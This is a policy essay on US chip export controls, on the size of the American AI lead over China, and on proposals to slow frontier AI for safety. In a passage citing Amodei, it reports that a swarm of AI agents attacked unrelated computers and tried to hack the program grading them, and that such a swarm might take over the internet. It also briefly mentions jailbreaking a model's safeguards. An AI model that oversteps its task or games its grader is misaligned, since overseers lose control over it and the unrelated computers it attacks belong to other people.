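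Accounts with American AI companies complicate this picture, because they could support large operations too. Anthropic said Chinese firms had collected 180 million messages in five months, which is about as many requests as 11,000 intrusions on the scale of Vapor Panda's would take. Hacking requests are easier to recognise than the ordinary coding questions that distillers send, so an attacker would probably lose its accounts long before reaching that number. But the American companies' monitoring would have stopped it, not chip export controls.

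*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute controls "harden only a high-end perimeter" and leave other dangerous uses of AI open. The autumn attacks support this argument, because Vapor Panda used a cheap published model, old techniques and probably fewer chips than many universities own. A Chinese campaign running 64,000 agents on a stolen copy of Mythos would need far more chips, and the compute ratio would limit how long Beijing could sustain it.

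## How long a lead do supporters want, and at what cost?

Patel wanted a lead so that American companies could patch their software before Chinese hackers had a model like Mythos. Other supporters of the controls want one for larger purposes, such as writing the world's rules for AI, bargaining with Beijing from a position of strength, or slowing development to make it safer. These probably take longer than patching, but few supporters say how much longer.

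### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic is the main exception. In its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, the company said the best American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It chose that year because it expects AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies to exist by then.

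In Anthropic's favourable scenario, Washington closes the gaps in the controls, and Chinese laboratories don't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Defenders use the American models to secure their networks against Chinese hackers. Most countries buy American AI, which brings the United States more allies and talent, and the lead keeps growing.

In the unfavourable scenario, Washington loosens the controls or leaves the gaps in them open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get further into infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres abroad with older chips, which China can spare because its own laboratories use American chips.

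Anthropic recommends three policies to the US government. The first is to stop chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and leaks in the controls on chipmaking machines. The November rule on renting has since dealt with part of this. The second is to make clear that large-scale distillation is illegal and help American companies share information about it. The third is to promote exports of American chips and models. Anthropic would profit from all three, since they hold back its competitors or help sell American AI.

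The scenarios are hypothetical, and Anthropic doesn't calculate how its policies would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The formula for converting a compute ratio into months gives a rough check. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. With no distillation, that ratio would give a lead of about 11 months if effective compute grew thirteenfold a year, and 18 months if it grew fivefold. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible at those rates.

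But Anthropic also expects progress to speed up. If models in both countries improved twice as fast, the same ratio would give a lead of only six to nine months, and a 12-month lead would require a ratio of between 25 and 169 to one. Anthropic argues that the Americans will speed up more than the Chinese, because more compute lets laboratories run more experiments and American models will increasingly help to build their successors. That could happen, but then the target depends on AI research accelerating in one country and not the other, which chip controls can't guarantee.

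### A lead to spend on safety

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

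He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. The lead over China limits how much of that time American companies can take by themselves. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

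According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in his second essay, published on 30 November, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a 12-month lead would cover only the shorter of the periods he wants, and American companies would use up the whole lead. The longer period would require a longer lead or an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the United States to seek such an agreement while "holding the line on export controls".

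Anthropic has already started to use up some of the lead. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which is between a tenth and a quarter of the lead Amodei describes. The company also waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A wait like that shortens the lead by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

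If American companies use six months of their lead to slow development, defenders have less time to prepare before China matches the next model. The same months can serve both purposes only when a company holds back a finished model, because safety researchers can then test it while defenders use it to find flaws.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, writing with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer lead. They think it would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States leverage in negotiations, although they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. Amodei is more confident. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security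 bills on chips and chipmaking.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, that they wanted stricter controls so that the United States would be further ahead and could feel more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development, since no lead will ever be large enough.

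Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, but people who fear losing find Chinese advantages to worry about, such as electricity, data or talent. She argues that most of these fears are exaggerated or have little to do with who builds the best models. For example, of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

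In 2025 CSIS made the related complaint that the controls aim to push China back "as far as possible" without well-defined measures of success. Anthropic does give a number, a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't propose that American companies slow down once they reach it, and in its favourable scenario the lead keeps growing.

Qian's criticism fits the government better than it fits Amodei, who has begun to slow his own company down with its current lead. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Someone who believes that would have no reason to relax with a lead of 12 months, or even 24.

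Supporters should be able to calculate a sufficient lead by adding the time safety work needs to the lead the United States still wants afterwards, then subtracting any time Chinese laboratories lose by slowing down too. They have mostly not given figures for the first two, but ChinaTalk has tried to estimate the third.

### What Chinese laboratories would do

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that if American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow down too, rather than carry on at much the same rate and eventually overtake them, as many people assume. Its reason was that Chinese laboratories gain so much from following American ones, and would have less to follow. It put them six to seven months behind and estimated that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this "drafting".

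In one of the two kinds of slowdown ChinaTalk considered, the government limits what goes into a model, such as the compute a company may use or how far it may automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a sizeable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. With effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, giving up half of their training compute would set American laboratories back only about three months.

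They might lose even less, depending on how following works. Following could reduce the gap by a fixed number of months, however far behind Chinese laboratories are, or by a share of the gap. The table shows what each assumption implies, starting from the 13-month lead that a ratio of 16 to one would give without any following.

| What American laboratories do | Lead if following is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if following wins back half the gap |
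|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Use half as much training compute | About 3 months | About 5 months |
| Lose six months of progress | About 2 weeks | 3.5 months |

The right-hand column is closer to ChinaTalk's reasoning, but no American slowdown has yet tested it. In both columns, a moderate limit on compute leaves the United States ahead. But if the United States stopped completely, Chinese laboratories would eventually pass it, because they can also make progress without anyone to follow.

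In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American laboratories keep building models but test finished ones for longer before releasing them. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would also go without about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change, or even widen. American companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

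This seems to give more time for testing and patching with little sacrifice. But it doesn't address Amodei's main worry, because AI could go on building better AI inside the laboratories. It also wouldn't stop Chinese spies from stealing the unreleased models.

### The cost to American chipmakers

Huang objects that the controls give Huawei the world's second-largest computing market. Huawei can grow there, build up software around its chips and later compete everywhere else. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they design popular open models to run best on Huawei's chips, he argued, buyers in India, Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia will have a reason to choose Huawei too. He cites telecommunications equipment as a precedent, saying American policy drove the American industry out of most of the world. Huang (2026) listed as his first principle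 that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December.

Nvidia has lost sales in China. In testimony published by Brookings, Kyle Chan told Congress that Nvidia had at least 90% of the country's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it in 2025. Huang has valued the market at $50 billion. American policy is partly responsible for the lost sales, but Beijing has also restricted sales of the H200, according to an August Nvidia filing cited by The Korea Times.

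The loss also matters less while chips are scarce. Huang told Patel that demand exceeded supply, so Nvidia can usually sell a chip to another buyer if it can't sell it in China. He expected none of the shortages to last more than two or three years. If he is right, the controls will cost Nvidia more towards the end of the decade than they do now.

The spread of a rival technology is still mostly a forecast. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but Huang said in April that those models were built on Nvidia's technology. NDTV reports that Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, but Huawei can't yet make enough chips for China, so it has few to sell abroad.

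Patel doubted that selling to China would keep it dependent on Nvidia. He pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there, but Chinese companies came to dominate electric cars and phones. He added that American laboratories already run the same models on several kinds of chip. Huang replied that switching chips takes a lot of work, while a driver can change car brands in a day. Huang's point seems stronger for a government buying its first AI data centre than for a company like Anthropic, which can pay engineers to move its models.

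### Rare earths and other retaliation

China can also answer American controls with its own. It supplies rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as drones and guided missiles. In a 2025 truce, China guaranteed supplies in return for lower American tariffs. Chan told NDTV in September 2026 that Washington "has to tread carefully" now that Beijing has such tools.

The threat of retaliation may already have weakened the controls. NDTV reported that the Trump administration had held back from harsher action against smuggling in South-East Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. This evidence is circumstantial, because the administration also had other reasons to avoid a confrontation. Two months later it issued the rule on renting, so fear of retaliation didn't stop it from acting. It is not known how Beijing will respond to that rule. Chan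 also noted that American data centres use many Chinese components. If China withheld them, it could slow the growth of American compute and so reduce the ratio that the controls are meant to protect.

A more speculative concern is that export controls might make China more willing to invade Taiwan. McFaul argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that if China were completely independent of the American economy, its leaders would have less to lose by invading the island. But he is arguing against cutting all trade, and AI chips are a small part of the trade between the two countries.

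### Talks on AI safety

Anthropic claims that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it more influence. Anthropic offers no historical case or data for this. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by contrast expects China to refuse any agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States will have to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal. If he is right, the growing lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario might strengthen Washington's bargaining position, but only if Washington were willing to give up some of that lead.

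In September 2026, with the controls in place, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. This is evidence that talks and chip controls can coexist. It doesn't support Anthropic's claim about large leads, because the lead at the time was a matter of months.

In an editorial, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The editorial is a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators would accept in private, but it suggests that Beijing doesn't see controls and cooperation as separate issues.

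*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of two countries competing on AI, from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In one outcome, the leading country pauses while the other sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes convinced that a catastrophe would do more damage than it had thought, but getting fewer chips doesn't make it stop. The model doesn't show what Chinese leaders believe, but if it is roughly right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents may do more to bring about an agreement than a longer lead would.

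Either way, each government would need to check that the other was keeping its promises. During the Cold War, governments could count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running a model to answer customers' questions.

### Theft and the pressure to race

China has more to gain from stealing when it can buy or rent less. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang faced questions about the Megaspeed executive. She had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to US officials cited in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Officials reportedly believe her task included pushing for sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, according to 80,000 Hours. Huang testified that he never gave her sensitive information.

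If the officials are right, the controls made American chips valuable enough to justify an intelligence operation. But Chinese spies were stealing American technology long before 2022, and nobody has measured how much the controls increased the theft. A longer lead would also make each theft more valuable. Stealing the best American model would move China forward by perhaps seven months today, but by one or two years in Anthropic's favourable scenario.

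Supporters and critics both worry about racing, for different reasons. Anthropic argues that when Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release products without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. It points out that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Haste, different laws and different priorities may each explain part of that difference. If haste is the cause, falling further behind could make Chinese laboratories even less careful.

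Critics reply that talk of a race creates the pressure. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents how American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The chip controls came four years later, so they didn't create this argument, but insisting that every month counts makes it harder to answer.

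Even a two-year lead over China would leave American companies racing one another. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei wants these companies to agree to limit the rate of progress, but they would need the government's support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
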